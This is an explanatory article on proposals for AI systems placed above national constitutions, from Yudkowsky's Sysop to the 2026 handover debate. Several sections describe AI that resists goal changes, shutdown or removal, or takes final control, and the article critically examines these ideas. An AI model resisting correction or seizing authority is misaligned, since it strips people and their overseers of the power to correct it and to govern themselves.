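# AI systems that would coordinate or constrain national constitutions and legal institutions, and the objections to their legitimacy

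## What would it mean to place an AI system above national constitutions?

A coordinating AI is a proposed AI system that would hold a standing role across the institutions of several states. Proposals range from software that finds conflicts between national laws to a system that enforces common rules on governments. As of December 2026, no AI system holds such a role.

Governments are mostly working on the reverse problem of bringing AI under law. In September 2026, the international lawyers Koh and Walton called for urgent international legal efforts to regulate the technology (*How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*). *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers jurisdictions, including the European Union, that host no developer of the most advanced models. Only 22 percent of the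 provisions it maps are in binding law, and almost every public body that evaluates AI models there lacks the power to act on its findings, so even the human institutions closest to this field mostly give advice.

### Constitutions, sovereignty and consent

A constitution is the set of norms that creates, structures and usually limits the powers of government. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constitutionalism* divides those powers into making laws, carrying them out and judging disputes under them. Most written constitutions also set out how they may be changed, and they make change hard, for instance by requiring a referendum or a supermajority vote. Lawyers call this entrenchment. The encyclopedia illustrates it with an imaginary queen, Regina, who may legislate on anything except religion. The exception binds her if she must persuade two thirds of her subjects before removing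 it, but it is doubtful that it does if she can remove it whenever she likes.

Sovereignty is a state's final legal authority over its own territory and people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sovereignty* explains that "authority" here means a right to command, which force alone does not give. *The Constitutional Dimension of AI* (Simoncini, 2026) cites the Latin formula for a sovereign as *superiorem non recognoscens*, one who recognises no superior. Taken literally, the formula rules out any authority above a state, whether human or machine.

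States have nevertheless agreed to a good deal of outside authority. They usually do so through delegation, in which a body that holds a decision-making power transfers it to another on stated terms. Bradley and Kelley (2008), in *The Concept of International Delegation*, apply the term internationally when at least two states empower an international body to decide or act. A mere promise between states does not count, because it gives no other body any power. Koremenos (2008), in *When, What, and Why do States Choose to Delegate?*, found some delegation in almost half of all international agreements, most often of the power to settle disputes.

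Some of the resulting institutions are supranational, meaning their decisions bind their member states. One example is the Court of Justice of the European Union. National courts must often ask it what EU law means and then apply its answer. Under the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union*, however, the Union has only the powers that its members confer on it, and they keep all others. Members run trade policy jointly through EU institutions, for example, but many remain sovereign over defence. Article 50 of the treaty also lets any member leave, as the United Kingdom voted to do in 2016.

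Placing an AI system "above" national constitutions can mean two things. Its decisions might prevail over national law when the two conflict, while its authority still comes from states that granted it and can withdraw. The system would then be a new kind of treaty body. Alternatively, its authority might not depend on any state's consent, in which case sovereignty would have moved to the system.

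Simoncini would probably find this too simple. He argues that sovereignty has become "essentially technical", because a state or company that controls flows of information through AI can steer behaviour. If he is right, AI could come to dominate constitutional governments without a treaty. By the encyclopedia's definition, though, that would be power without the right to command, and a system could have a great deal of such power without holding any office.

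### Five roles and one accident

Laws on reporting AI accidents already differ. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) reports that the EU's AI Act sets deadlines of two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and fifteen days otherwise. California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced models, allows fifteen days, or 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027 (METR, *Frontier AI regulations*), shortens the general window to 72 hours (Future of Privacy Forum, *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart*, 2026). A company can meet all of these deadlines by working to the shortest one, so an example of a true conflict would have to be hypothetical.

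Suppose a state, Norland, requires developers to send its regulator the full technical record of any serious AI accident within 72 hours, and its constitution guarantees citizens access to such records. A second state, Estmark, treats the same records as security secrets and forbids anyone to send them abroad for thirty days. Its constitution gives the government final authority over national security. If an AI system belonging to a company with offices in both states shuts down a power grid they share, the company will have to break one of the two laws within 72 hours.

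A coordinating AI could have very different amounts of power in this dispute. Bradley and Kelley distinguish eight types of authority that states delegate, from research and advice up to legislation. For this section, it is enough to distinguish five roles for the AI.

| Role | Power it carries | Nearest human counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser | Gathers facts and recommends | The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses research and sets out options |
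| Translator | Matches the terms and procedures of one legal system to those of another | The OECD, whose framework for reporting AI incidents offers one definition for many jurisdictions |
| Arbiter | Decides disputes between states | The International Court of Justice |
| Enforcer | Checks compliance and makes decisions take effect | The UN Security Council, when it imposes sanctions |
| Ruler | Makes the rules and fixes the extent of its own powers | An absolute monarch |

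As an adviser, the system reads both statutes and both constitutions and reports that the company cannot obey both laws. It may recommend a fix, such as sending the record to Norland's regulator in confidence and publishing it after thirty days. Either government can ignore the recommendation, which does not itself change the law.

As a translator, the system converts a report written for Estmark's authorities into the form that Norland's law requires, and Norland's regulator can send the result back. Translation cannot resolve this conflict, because one state commands what the other forbids. But it gives the system more power than it seems to. The EU's definition of a "serious incident" requires harm that has already happened. California's "critical safety incident" also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get round controls, even if nobody is hurt. When translating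 a Californian report for the EU, the system has to omit such a case or stretch a European category to include it, and a regulator who sees only the finished form may never learn that the system made a choice. Bishop Hoadly told the English king in 1717 that whoever has the ultimate authority to interpret the laws is the real law-giver. That overstates the power of a translator whom officials can correct, but it would be much closer to the truth if they stopped checking its work.

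An arbiter makes decisions, and might rule that Norland's regulator receives the record under seal on day three and that Norland's public sees it on day thirty. The decision need not be binding, since Bradley and Kelley also count mediation and advisory opinions as delegated adjudication. If the treaty makes decisions binding but requires a state's consent to each case, the state can refuse beforehand. Refusing to comply afterwards breaches international law, though the breach may have few consequences. Judgments of the International Court of Justice bind the states in the case, and the winner can ask the Security Council to enforce them, but a permanent member can veto enforcement. The Council had never enforced a judgment when Bradley and Kelley wrote in 2008.

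The enforcer can act on its ruling even if Estmark objects, either by suspending Estmark's benefits under the treaty or by releasing the record from a server that the system controls. A less visible method would be for Estmark's own courts to apply the ruling as domestic law, much as national courts in the EU apply rulings of the Court of Justice. Estmark's government can no longer refuse the individual decision, but it can leave the treaty if the treaty allows it and Estmark can still manage without the system.

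An AI system acting as a ruler can make rules without waiting for a dispute. It writes the reporting rule for both states, decides for itself that accident reporting falls within its remit, and may decide next year that the power grid does too. Norland's guarantee of access and Estmark's security clause apply only as far as the system allows, and nobody can lawfully refuse. A ruler is distinct because it sets the limits of its own power. EU institutions also make binding rules for their members, but only within powers that the members conferred.

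### Coordinating and constraining

Some proponents promise a system that would coordinate national constitutions without overriding any of them. Whether a design keeps that promise depends more on the consequences attached to the system's output than on what the system computes. A system coordinates states if it helps them fit their laws together while leaving each free to decline, and it constrains them if it removes an option or attaches a penalty to it. For example, a system that only reports conflicts between two states' laws leaves both states free. If a treaty made any provision that the system marked as conflicting lapse at once, the same software could strike down laws with the same output.

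Bradley and Kelley measure the legal effect of a delegation by asking whether a body's output is binding and whether anyone can enforce it. They rate the Security Council and the EU high on both, and the UN Human Rights Council high on obligation but low on enforcement, which gives it a moderate effect overall. On this scale, the bare report to Norland and Estmark ranks at the bottom and the automatic lapse near the top.

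A body can also move up the scale without any change to its mandate. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which two UN agencies set up in the 1960s, issues nonbinding food standards. A 1994 World Trade Organization agreement then made those standards the default rules, so a state that wants stricter ones must produce scientific evidence of a risk that makes them necessary. The EU lost a case about hormones in beef on this point. An AI adviser could gain power in the same way if courts or trade agreements began to presume that its findings were correct. Anyone judging a proposal therefore has to look at the institutions around the system as well as the system itself.

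Coordination does not require a superior body. In July 2026 Illinois passed a law that requires AI developers to have independent auditors check their safety practices. Dunne (2026), writing for George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center, describes it as the third law in what looks like a deliberately coordinated set, alongside those of California and New York, with shared scope, definitions and core obligations. The case shows legislatures aligning their rules without anyone above them deciding the result, but it proves little about rival powers, because American states are not sovereign and have long copied one another.

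### Legitimacy and accountability

Legitimacy is the right to make binding decisions, as distinct from the power to impose them. Perceived legitimacy is the degree to which the people affected believe that a decision-maker has that right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) traces the study of such beliefs to the sociologist Max Weber, who held that people may accept an authority out of tradition, faith in a leader or trust in its legality. Such beliefs can be mistaken. Suppose that people in Norland and Estmark came to trust an AI arbiter more than their own courts. A survey could establish that they trusted it, but not that it had the right to overrule their parliaments. A properly authorised arbiter could also be unpopular.

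A body's right to decide may rest on how it decides or on what its decisions achieve. The arbiter would have a stronger claim by the first standard if both parliaments had ratified the treaty and both governments had argued their case under the same rules, and by the second if regulators learned of accidents sooner and fewer people died. If Norland had forced the treaty on a weaker Estmark and the arbiter then halved the deaths, the arbiter would do well by the second standard and badly by the first. Philosophers disagree about whether either standard is enough alone.

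Accountability is a decision-maker's duty to explain itself to someone who can judge it, correct it and impose consequences. Bradley and Kelley describe international delegation as part of a longer chain in which citizens delegate authority to a legislature, the legislature to an executive, and the executive to an international body, which may delegate it again. The EU treaty relies on such a chain when it describes the governments in its Council as "democratically accountable" to their parliaments or their citizens. An AI arbiter would probably come last in the chain, taking cases from a council of ministers. Norland's voters could remove their minister, and the minister could put questions to the council, but this would not make the arbiter accountable unless the council could obtain an explanation from it, reverse its ruling and replace it.

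## Who has proposed it, and in what forms?

The early proposals for an AI above governments came from theorists of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually every intellectual task, rather than from constitutional lawyers. They wanted an AI strong enough to stop anyone from building or misusing a dangerous one, and states hardly figure in their plans. Later proposals included treaties. In late 2026 the heads of several AI companies began publicly debating a more drastic idea, that humanity should hand final control of its future to AI.

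### The Sysop, the singleton and the AI Nanny

In 2001 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, described a "Sysop", named after the system operator who runs a shared computer. *The Sysop and the Cassandra* (2025), a blogger's memoir of a talk Yudkowsky gave to five people at about that time, describes it as an artificial superintelligence with absolute control that would enforce safety and prevent rogue AIs.

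The Sysop would extend to the physical world the kind of permissions that an operating system enforces on a shared computer, where users can do what they like with their own files but cannot alter anyone else's. People could live as they chose, but an attempt to injure someone against that person's will would fail, as would an attempt to build a rival superintelligence.

Of the five roles, the Sysop's is that of a restrained ruler, because no outside institution could change the permissions. Its programmers would supply its first aims. Yudkowsky wanted it to treat their instructions as correctable evidence about what is right, and he set no date for it to stop. In writing, he presented the Sysop as a guess at what a benevolent superintelligence might choose to do, so the memoir makes it sound more like a construction plan than it was. By 2025 he was calling for a worldwide ban on building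 superintelligence.

In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) named the wider category a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and it effectively controls the major features of its domain. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or an AI that nobody could thwart would each qualify.

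Bostrom was classifying possible futures, so he left open who would set a singleton's aims and how long it would last. But a singleton can by definition defeat every threat to its supremacy, so nobody could remove it unless it let them. Voters in a world republic could still change their government from within, since they are part of the singleton. If the singleton is an AI, a human override would work only as long as the AI complied with it. An AI arbiter that states are free to leave is not a singleton, even if its rulings are important.

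The AI researcher Ben Goertzel came closest to a specification. In *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity Until It's Better Understood?* (2012), he imagined a machine somewhat more intelligent than humans, with access to surveillance systems worldwide and control of a large force of robots. Its main job would be to hold back the singularity, the point at which AI improves itself faster than people can follow, either permanently or until people understood it better. It would also protect people from other dangerous technologies, such as synthetic biology. Goertzel discussed the Nanny as an option humanity might come to want, but did not campaign for it.

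The Nanny's builders would write its goals in advance. It would work to abolish disease, involuntary death and shortages of basic goods such as food and housing. It would strongly resist changing its goals or raising its own intelligence quickly. It would avoid actions that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew of them beforehand, and it would listen to thoughtful people who believed it had misread its instructions. It would have to give up control of the world within 200 years.

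That deadline resembles a sunset clause, which makes a law expire, but the Nanny would yield to a more intelligent AI rather than return power to humans. The majority rule is also weaker than it looks, because nobody votes. The Nanny predicts what people would think of an action they have not heard about, then acts on that prediction. Its stated purpose is enforcement, but it comes very close to being a ruler because no state could refuse it. Its fixed goals would give humans more say at the start than the Sysop would, but if the builders wrote those goals badly, the Nanny's resistance to changing them would make the mistake hard to correct.

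### A layer over three constitutions

A short post on a personal blog in February 2026 deals with constitutions directly. It proposes a "meta-constitutional layer" above the United States, China and Europe, which an AI would help to run. The post is one person's sketch, with no draft treaty or institution behind it. It is useful here because it explicitly promises to coordinate states without overriding them, a promise that more prominent writers leave vague.

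The author compares the layer to the protocols that let computers exchange data over the internet, to international industrial standards, and to Bretton Woods, the post-war system that tied national currencies to the dollar. The AI would look for conflicts between national rules, help harmonise laws, including safety standards for AI, and model cross-border dangers, such as a spreading financial crisis. It would govern dealings between national systems and leave states to govern people.

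The design would take layered authority and the protection of rights from Europe, adversarial checks and dispersed power from the United States, and long-term planning and large-scale coordination from China. It is not obvious that these strengths can be combined. For example, the power of courts to halt a government programme, a strength of the American system, could obstruct a plan that runs for decades. The author offers no rule for choosing between strengths that conflict.

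Humans would keep the final say as administrators of the system, which reverses the arrangement in Yudkowsky's scenario, and nobody, including the AI, could rewrite the rules alone. The layer described so far only advises and translates. But the author also wants it to prevent "catastrophic drift" and to stop any actor from pursuing a goal without restraint, which advice and translation alone cannot do. Suppose the layer found that Estmark, the imaginary state with the strict secrecy law, was training an AI that endangered its neighbours, and Estmark refused to halt. The author does not explain what would happen next. If the layer only reported the danger, Estmark would continue the training, but if someone forced Estmark to comply, the layer would have overridden a state.

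The comparison with Bretton Woods shows why the answer matters. That system worked while governments followed its rules. In 1971 the United States, its most powerful member, unilaterally stopped exchanging dollars for gold, and no other member could prevent it.

The AI's motives are also a problem. In the author's account, the AI limits itself because its survival depends on a stable world. It treats pluralism, legitimacy and openness to correction as survival strategies, not moral principles. That motive gives it a reason to accept limits only while they help it survive, so it would have no reason to comply if its human administrators decided to switch it off.

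### A treaty first, and AI afterwards

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a far more detailed plan, *AI 2040* (Larsen, Dean and colleagues, 2026). In its earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, the group foresaw either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. That scenario includes a fictional AI called Consensus-1, which serves both the United States and China. *AI 2040* describes what the group would like to happen instead, which it calls Plan A.

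Plan A begins in 2029, when the United States and China agree not to race each other to superintelligence. All AI research becomes public, so that each country can see what the others are doing and enforce common limits. Dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders, and together they delay superintelligence until 2040. The two countries also adopt "mutually assured compute destruction", under which each can destroy the chips and data centres that the other's AI runs on. As with nuclear deterrence, neither side expects to gain by breaking the deal.

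The parts of the plan depend on one another. A threat to destroy data centres deters cheating only if the other side would notice the cheating, and open research helps it do so. Openness also lets more companies catch up, which Larsen and colleagues want because they fear that a small group, or even one person, could control the world's only superintelligences. In this respect, their plan is the opposite of a singleton. During the deal, human officials run the treaty and AI holds no authority over governments.

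In the epilogue, by contrast, people leave much of the world's direction to AI. This is a handover, the deliberate transfer of final control over society's direction from humans to AI. In *Handing over humanity*, the scientist and writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026) considers *AI 2040* the most concrete account of a handover.

Larsen and colleagues recommend that governments adopt Plan A, though they do not expect them to. The effects that follow in the story are their prediction of what would happen if governments did. The deal, the open research and the deterrence are therefore advice, while the epilogue is a forecast. The advice and the forecast are not completely separate, since Larsen and colleagues also call Plan A a "positive vision", and a reader may fairly ask whether they are content with the handover they foresee at its end. Still, a government could sign the 2029 deal and reject the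 ending, because an agreement to approach superintelligence slowly does not settle who should be in charge once it exists.

A scenario is limited evidence. Larsen and colleagues defend the form as "scenario scrutiny", which means writing a detailed and plausible story in which a policy succeeds and seeing where the story becomes hard to believe. They drew on tabletop exercises, in which participants act out a crisis, and on talks with policymakers and experts at AI companies. This method can expose a gap in a plan, but a story without obvious gaps may still be wrong. Even in their scenario, governments carry out Plan A imperfectly and only just in time. The 2029 date is a narrative convenience. They would like governments to act soon, because they think companies will probably build AI smarter than humans within one to ten years.

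### Scott Alexander's five versions of handover

In October 2026 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, defended handover in an essay, *Against Against Handover*, partly by treating government as a service. Michael Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: ‘Handoverism’* that Alexander separates two views that critics tend to conflate. Successionism is the belief that AI should replace humans as rulers of the Earth even at the expense of human interests, and almost everyone in AI safety rejects it. Handoverism, which Alexander finds plausible, puts human interests first but holds that people may serve them best by giving control to aligned AIs, meaning AIs whose aims match what humans want from them.

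Parekh arranges five versions of handover on a scale that runs from human control today through "Kemalist AI", "President Claude", "Parliament of Angels" and "Night Watchman" to "God". The first four names are political allusions, and on their own they only suggest what each system would do.

Kemalism was the programme of Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, who founded modern Turkey. The Turkish army later saw itself as the guardian of his secular republic and removed several elected governments to protect it. An AI on that model would leave ordinary politics to humans and step in when they threatened the constitutional order. It would be an enforcer with one very large discretionary power, which is to decide when that order is under threat.

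The idea of a "President Claude," named after Anthropic's AI model, would put an AI in an office that humans already know how to limit. Presidents usually serve fixed terms alongside a legislature and courts, and in principle an AI president could too. A country that chose an AI president under its own constitution would remain sovereign, but an AI president of the world would stand above every constitution.

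*A Parliament of Angels* proposes many benevolent AIs that deliberate and vote. This would give some protection against a single faulty member, but much less against a fault they all shared, which is a real possibility if the same company trained them or they learned from the same data.

In political philosophy, a night-watchman state protects people from violence, theft and fraud, enforces contracts, and does nothing else. An AI night watchman would keep the peace and let people and states arrange the rest, much as the Sysop would. Parekh's scale places the watchman next to God, even though a president would manage far more of daily life. This may be because a watchman able to keep the peace among armed states would have to be stronger than all of them, and they could not dismiss it.

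On Teslo's reading, Alexander seems to favour the fifth version. If humans built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose its own direction and humanity's. They might simply tell it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". The AI would then be a ruler in the full sense, because humans would influence its aims only by building and checking it beforehand, and would reserve no power for themselves afterwards. The proposal therefore depends on the check, which Teslo doubts anyone could ever carry out.

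### The dispute of November and December 2026

Teslo published her criticism on November 11, 2026. She opens with an unnamed man at a large AI company, who told her that permanent rule by a benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome, but that he could see no other once superintelligence existed, and that it was better than everyone dying. Her main objection is about consent. Even if the AI treated people well, she finds it hard to see what democracy would mean in such a world, or when most of humanity would have agreed to it.

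She also estimates, according to Parekh, that 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community outside the companies holds some version of handoverism, and that the share is higher among people in core roles at the companies. The figure is one newcomer's impression, not a survey result, and it may combine people who welcome a handover with people who are resigned to one. Connor Williams (2026) repeated the figure a few weeks later in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, but described it as the share that "supports" handover.

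Critics have also blurred the categories. Jack Despain Zhou, who regards Alexander as a role model, writes in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude* (2026) that Alexander's instruction to the godlike AI gave him the same feeling as Elon Musk's remark that humanity could be a "biological bootloader" for superintelligence. A bootloader is a small program whose job ends once it has started a larger one. By Alexander's own distinction, Musk's remark is much closer to successionism than Alexander's proposal, which is meant to serve human interests.

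In *The Silent Consensus* (2026), Dean Ball named the resignation that Teslo had encountered. Ball is head of strategic futures at OpenAI and a former White House adviser on AI, but he presents the essay as his own view, not his employer's. The essay began as a Harvard lecture in October. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he told the audience that the industry largely accepts a future in which AI takes increasing control of companies and governing bodies. He said people accept this future because they think it is inevitable, not because they agree that it is good.

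Ball denies that this outcome is inevitable. He argued that five or ten years ago, people who hold this view would have expected AI with today's abilities to have caused far more unemployment and loss of human control than it has. This is reasonable evidence about the speed of change but weaker evidence about the outcome, since the handover could still happen slowly. He conceded that he could be wrong. The Harvard Crimson quotes him as saying that if autonomous AI companies began to beat human competitors, "many foundational tenets of liberalism may well have to go out the window".

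In *AI leaders push back on Anthropic vision* (November 25, 2026), Axios reporter Madison Mills described a widespread belief at Anthropic that people ought to let superintelligent AI make some decisions for them. She also wrote that some employees had reached a consensus that people will, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority. Both claims rest on unnamed sources. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that chief executive Dario Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains its models not to undermine human oversight.

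Mills's on-the-record evidence is narrower. Amodei said in a February interview that "we really want to turn it over" to AI in safety-critical cases. In a 2024 essay he sketched one possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what the systems think it makes sense to reward in humans. He has also said that people will want to stay in charge of many matters even where AI would decide better. Mills also cites an old company slide, made public through litigation, that describes a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, dates the slide to 2023 and doubts that it went through full corporate approval.

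Amodei answered the same day. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI, Amanda Castro reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026). He wrote that no gain in efficiency or security could justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". In his view, the report had blurred the difference between an AI that governs society and an AI that completes a whole task, such as designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its story. The difference is real, but some tasks, such as distributing a country's economic resources, are also a form of governing.

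Executives at two rival companies had already condemned handover, though neither mentioned Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". In September Altman had also told the UN Security Council that powerful AI should remain under human control and international oversight, which is the opposite of placing an AI above states.

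Castro notes that Altman's words closely resemble Amodei's stated position. Amodei accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", since every company in the argument sells systems that automate more and more work. All three men run or help to run competing businesses, and Anthropic had first sold shares to the public only days before. Their statements are good evidence of what each company is willing to defend in public, but weaker evidence of what it will build.

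Outside observers disagree about the denial. Mowshowitz finds it consistent with Amodei's other public statements and calls the Axios framing uncharitable, because people already give AI some decision-making power whenever they let it write code. He adds that Jan Leike, an alignment researcher who joined Anthropic in 2024, has disavowed the "silent consensus". Williams thinks it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports a handover, and that other Anthropic leaders have been much more explicit. Parekh lists Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown among those who expect a "handoff", based on a 2025 interview. Some people at AI companies do accept or welcome a handover, but nobody has measured how many, and none of the companies in the dispute defends it as policy.

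Mowshowitz complains that the people who reject handover have nothing to replace it with. Every alternative he knows of, except not building superintelligent AI, seems to him either worse or too unstable to last. He discusses one alternative proposed by the computer scientist Boaz Barak, which is to use AI to monitor AI and keep aligned systems ahead of misaligned ones. This would require a cap on the rate of progress, and Mowshowitz says Barak does not know a good way to set one.

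### The proposals compared

| Proposal | Kind of text | Role of the AI | Source of its authority | Human override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sysop (Yudkowsky, 2001) | Scenario | Ruler | Its own power; programmers supply its first aims | None from outside the system |
| Singleton (Bostrom) | Concept | Ruler, if the singleton is an AI | Left open; could be consent or conquest | Only if the AI permits it |
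| AI Nanny (Goertzel, 2012) | Design for discussion | Enforcer, close to ruler | The builders, who fix its goals | Humans may advise; after 200 years at most, another AI takes over |
| Meta-constitutional layer (2026) | Blog sketch | Adviser and translator, with some of an enforcer's tasks | States, which stay sovereign; no treaty drafted | Promised, without a procedure |
| Plan A in *AI 2040* | Recommendation, told as a story | None over governments | A deal between the United States and China | Humans run the deal |
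| Epilogue of *AI 2040* | Forecast, told as a story | Directs much of the world | People leave matters to it | Weaker than under the deal |
| Alexander's first four versions (2026) | Essay | Guardian, president, legislature or night watchman, going by the names | A human decision to hand over control | Easiest to imagine for a president with a fixed term |
| Alexander's "God" (2026) | Essay | Ruler | A human decision, after a check that the AI is aligned | None reserved after the handover |

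## What problems is it meant to solve?

The proposals address different problems. Yudkowsky and Goertzel feared technologies that no single government could contain. The blogger with the three constitutions worried about national rules that clash, and Plan A exists because the United States and China cannot rely on each other's promises. Many proponents also suspect that today's international institutions are too slow, or too easily blocked, to help. The best versions of these arguments come mostly from political scientists and lawyers who were not proposing an AI, so a reader can agree that the problems are real without accepting AI as the solution.

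### Promises that states cannot trust

War harms both sides, so two rational states should nearly always be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives two main reasons why they sometimes fail to. The first is private information. In 1904 Japan's leaders knew that their army was better than Russia's leaders believed. Russia had no reason to believe Japan if it simply said so, and proving it would have revealed Japan's plan of attack. The second is the commitment problem, in which all sides would gain from a deal but none can trust the others to keep it.

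He illustrates it with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both prefer peace to a gunfight. Without "an effective sheriff", neither can credibly promise to leave the other alone. A coordinating AI that acted as an enforcer would fill the sheriff's role.

A simple game shows how much an AI enforcer would have to do. Suppose two imaginary states, Norland and Estmark, each choose between restraint in developing dangerous AI and racing ahead. The payoffs are invented, but the dilemma depends only on their ranking.

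| | Estmark restrains itself | Estmark races |
|---|---|---|
| **Norland restrains itself** | 3 each | Norland 0, Estmark 5 |
| **Norland races** | Norland 5, Estmark 0 | 1 each |

If Estmark holds back, Norland gets 3 by holding back too and 5 by racing. If Estmark races, Norland gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. Racing is better for Norland in both cases. Estmark reasons the same way, so both race and get 1 each, although each would have gotten 3 if both had held back.

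An inspector who can penalize cheating changes these payoffs. Let *p* be the probability that a cheating state is caught and punished, *q* the probability that a compliant state is punished by mistake, and *S* the size of the penalty. Against a restrained rival, a compliant state can expect 3 − *qS* and a cheating state 5 − *pS*. Restraint is the better choice when 3 − *qS* is at least 5 − *pS*, which means (*p* − *q*)*S* must be at least 2. If the rival races, (*p* − *q*)*S* need only be at least 1, so a system that meets the stricter condition makes restraint the better choice whatever the rival does. With a penalty of 4, *p* must exceed *q* by at least 0.5 to meet that condition.

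| Case | *p* | *q* | *S* | Restraint pays | Cheating pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good detection, no penalty | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Good detection, moderate penalty | 0.9 | 0.1 | 4 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Poor detection, moderate penalty | 0.6 | 0.2 | 4 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Poor detection, heavy penalty | 0.6 | 0.2 | 12 | 0.6 | −2.2 |

A heavy penalty can deter cheating even when detection is poor, but false alarms impose that penalty on honest states too. In the last case, cheating is no longer worthwhile, but false alarms leave an honest state with an expected payoff of 0.6. Neither state would sign such a treaty, because each would get 1 from an open race.

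Better detection raises *p* or lowers *q* without requiring authority over any state. Norland and Estmark could agree to share data and let an AI system look for signs of cheating, while remaining free to ignore its findings. A penalty, however, requires someone able to impose it on a state that objects. Without a penalty, even perfect detection leaves cheating worth 5 and restraint worth 3. So the commitment problem supports giving an AI power over states only if the penalty has to come from an authority above them.

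Rivals can often keep a deal because they can punish each other for cheating. Suppose the deal renews every year, each side can see what the other did, and one act of cheating ends the deal for good. A state that cheats gains 2 points this year and loses 2 in every later year. It will keep the deal if it values each year's points at least half as much as those of the year before. Plan A relies on a harsher penalty of the same kind, the threat to destroy a rival's data centres.

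The threat of retaliation works only if the victim survives to carry it out. In Fearon's gunslinger example, repeated encounters don't help because the one who is shot cannot shoot back later. A race to superintelligence might be similar if the winner could disarm everyone else. The LessWrong essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk of pre-emptive war as one state approaches superintelligence.

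Fearon's model shows when that could happen. Suppose Norland would win a war 70 percent of the time if it struck first and 40 percent of the time if Estmark did, and war would cost each side a tenth of what is at stake. Norland will attack unless it can get at least 60 percent of the stakes peacefully, and Estmark will attack unless it can get at least 50 percent, so no division would keep the peace. If war cost each side a fifth instead, any share for Norland between 50 and 60 percent would. But Fearon doubted that leaders often face a first-strike advantage so large that no agreement can prevent war. Even in July 1914, when European leaders held extreme views about the advantage of striking first, he did not find them reasoning that war was inevitable whatever they agreed. He thought it more plausible that first-strike advantages make other quarrels harder to settle.

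The argument for an AI enforcer is strongest where a state could not recover from a single betrayal, but those are also the cases where an enforcer is hardest to establish. An AI that could punish a superpower would have to be stronger than it, and two rival superpowers would have to submit to the AI at about the same time. Each would have reason to fear that the other had not fully submitted, which is the commitment problem again.

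### Dangers that cross borders

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) and some grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His main example is "easy nukes". An atomic bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult to make. If it had required only glass, metal and a battery, a few people in every country could have destroyed cities, and no government could have kept the method secret for long.

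Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing what almost everyone condemns, and the world has no reliable way to solve its gravest coordination problems. People and governments also have varied motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. He defines devastation as at least the death of 15 percent of humanity, or a drop in world output of more than half for over a decade.

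Bostrom considers two remedies. States would need preventive policing if individuals could easily make nuclear weapons. He imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, while AI sorts the recordings and human officers decide whether to act. This would cost about $140 per person a year, or less than 1 percent of world output. The world would need global governance if a weapon rewarded whichever state used it first, because each state would be tempted to strike even though all would be better off if none did.

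Some dangers would require both surveillance within every state and a global authority to ensure it. If one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, a single state without adequate surveillance would endanger everyone. Bostrom compares such a state to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists, even if it is well run and refuses surveillance because its constitution protects privacy. This argument for global authority conflicts directly with national constitutions, because it implies that a state could wrong the rest of the world by upholding a right its citizens adopted to restrain their government.

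Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He says the case for surveillance and global governance is only about as strong as the hypothesis is probable, and he does not try to weigh that case against the drawbacks. One drawback is that if a pernicious ideology captured a world government, political progress might end permanently. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, a reply to an early version of the paper, Hanson (2018) doubted that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warned against relying too heavily on governance.

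Even if the hypothesis is true, it supports a narrower institution than most proponents of a coordinating AI want. The institution would have to prevent catastrophes, but it would not need to harmonise accident reports or reconcile constitutions. It would not even have to be an AI or be legitimate. Bostrom notes that one superpower strong enough to impose a solution in an emergency would meet the need the hypothesis describes, so the hypothesis gives Norland and Estmark little reason to trust an impartial arbiter.

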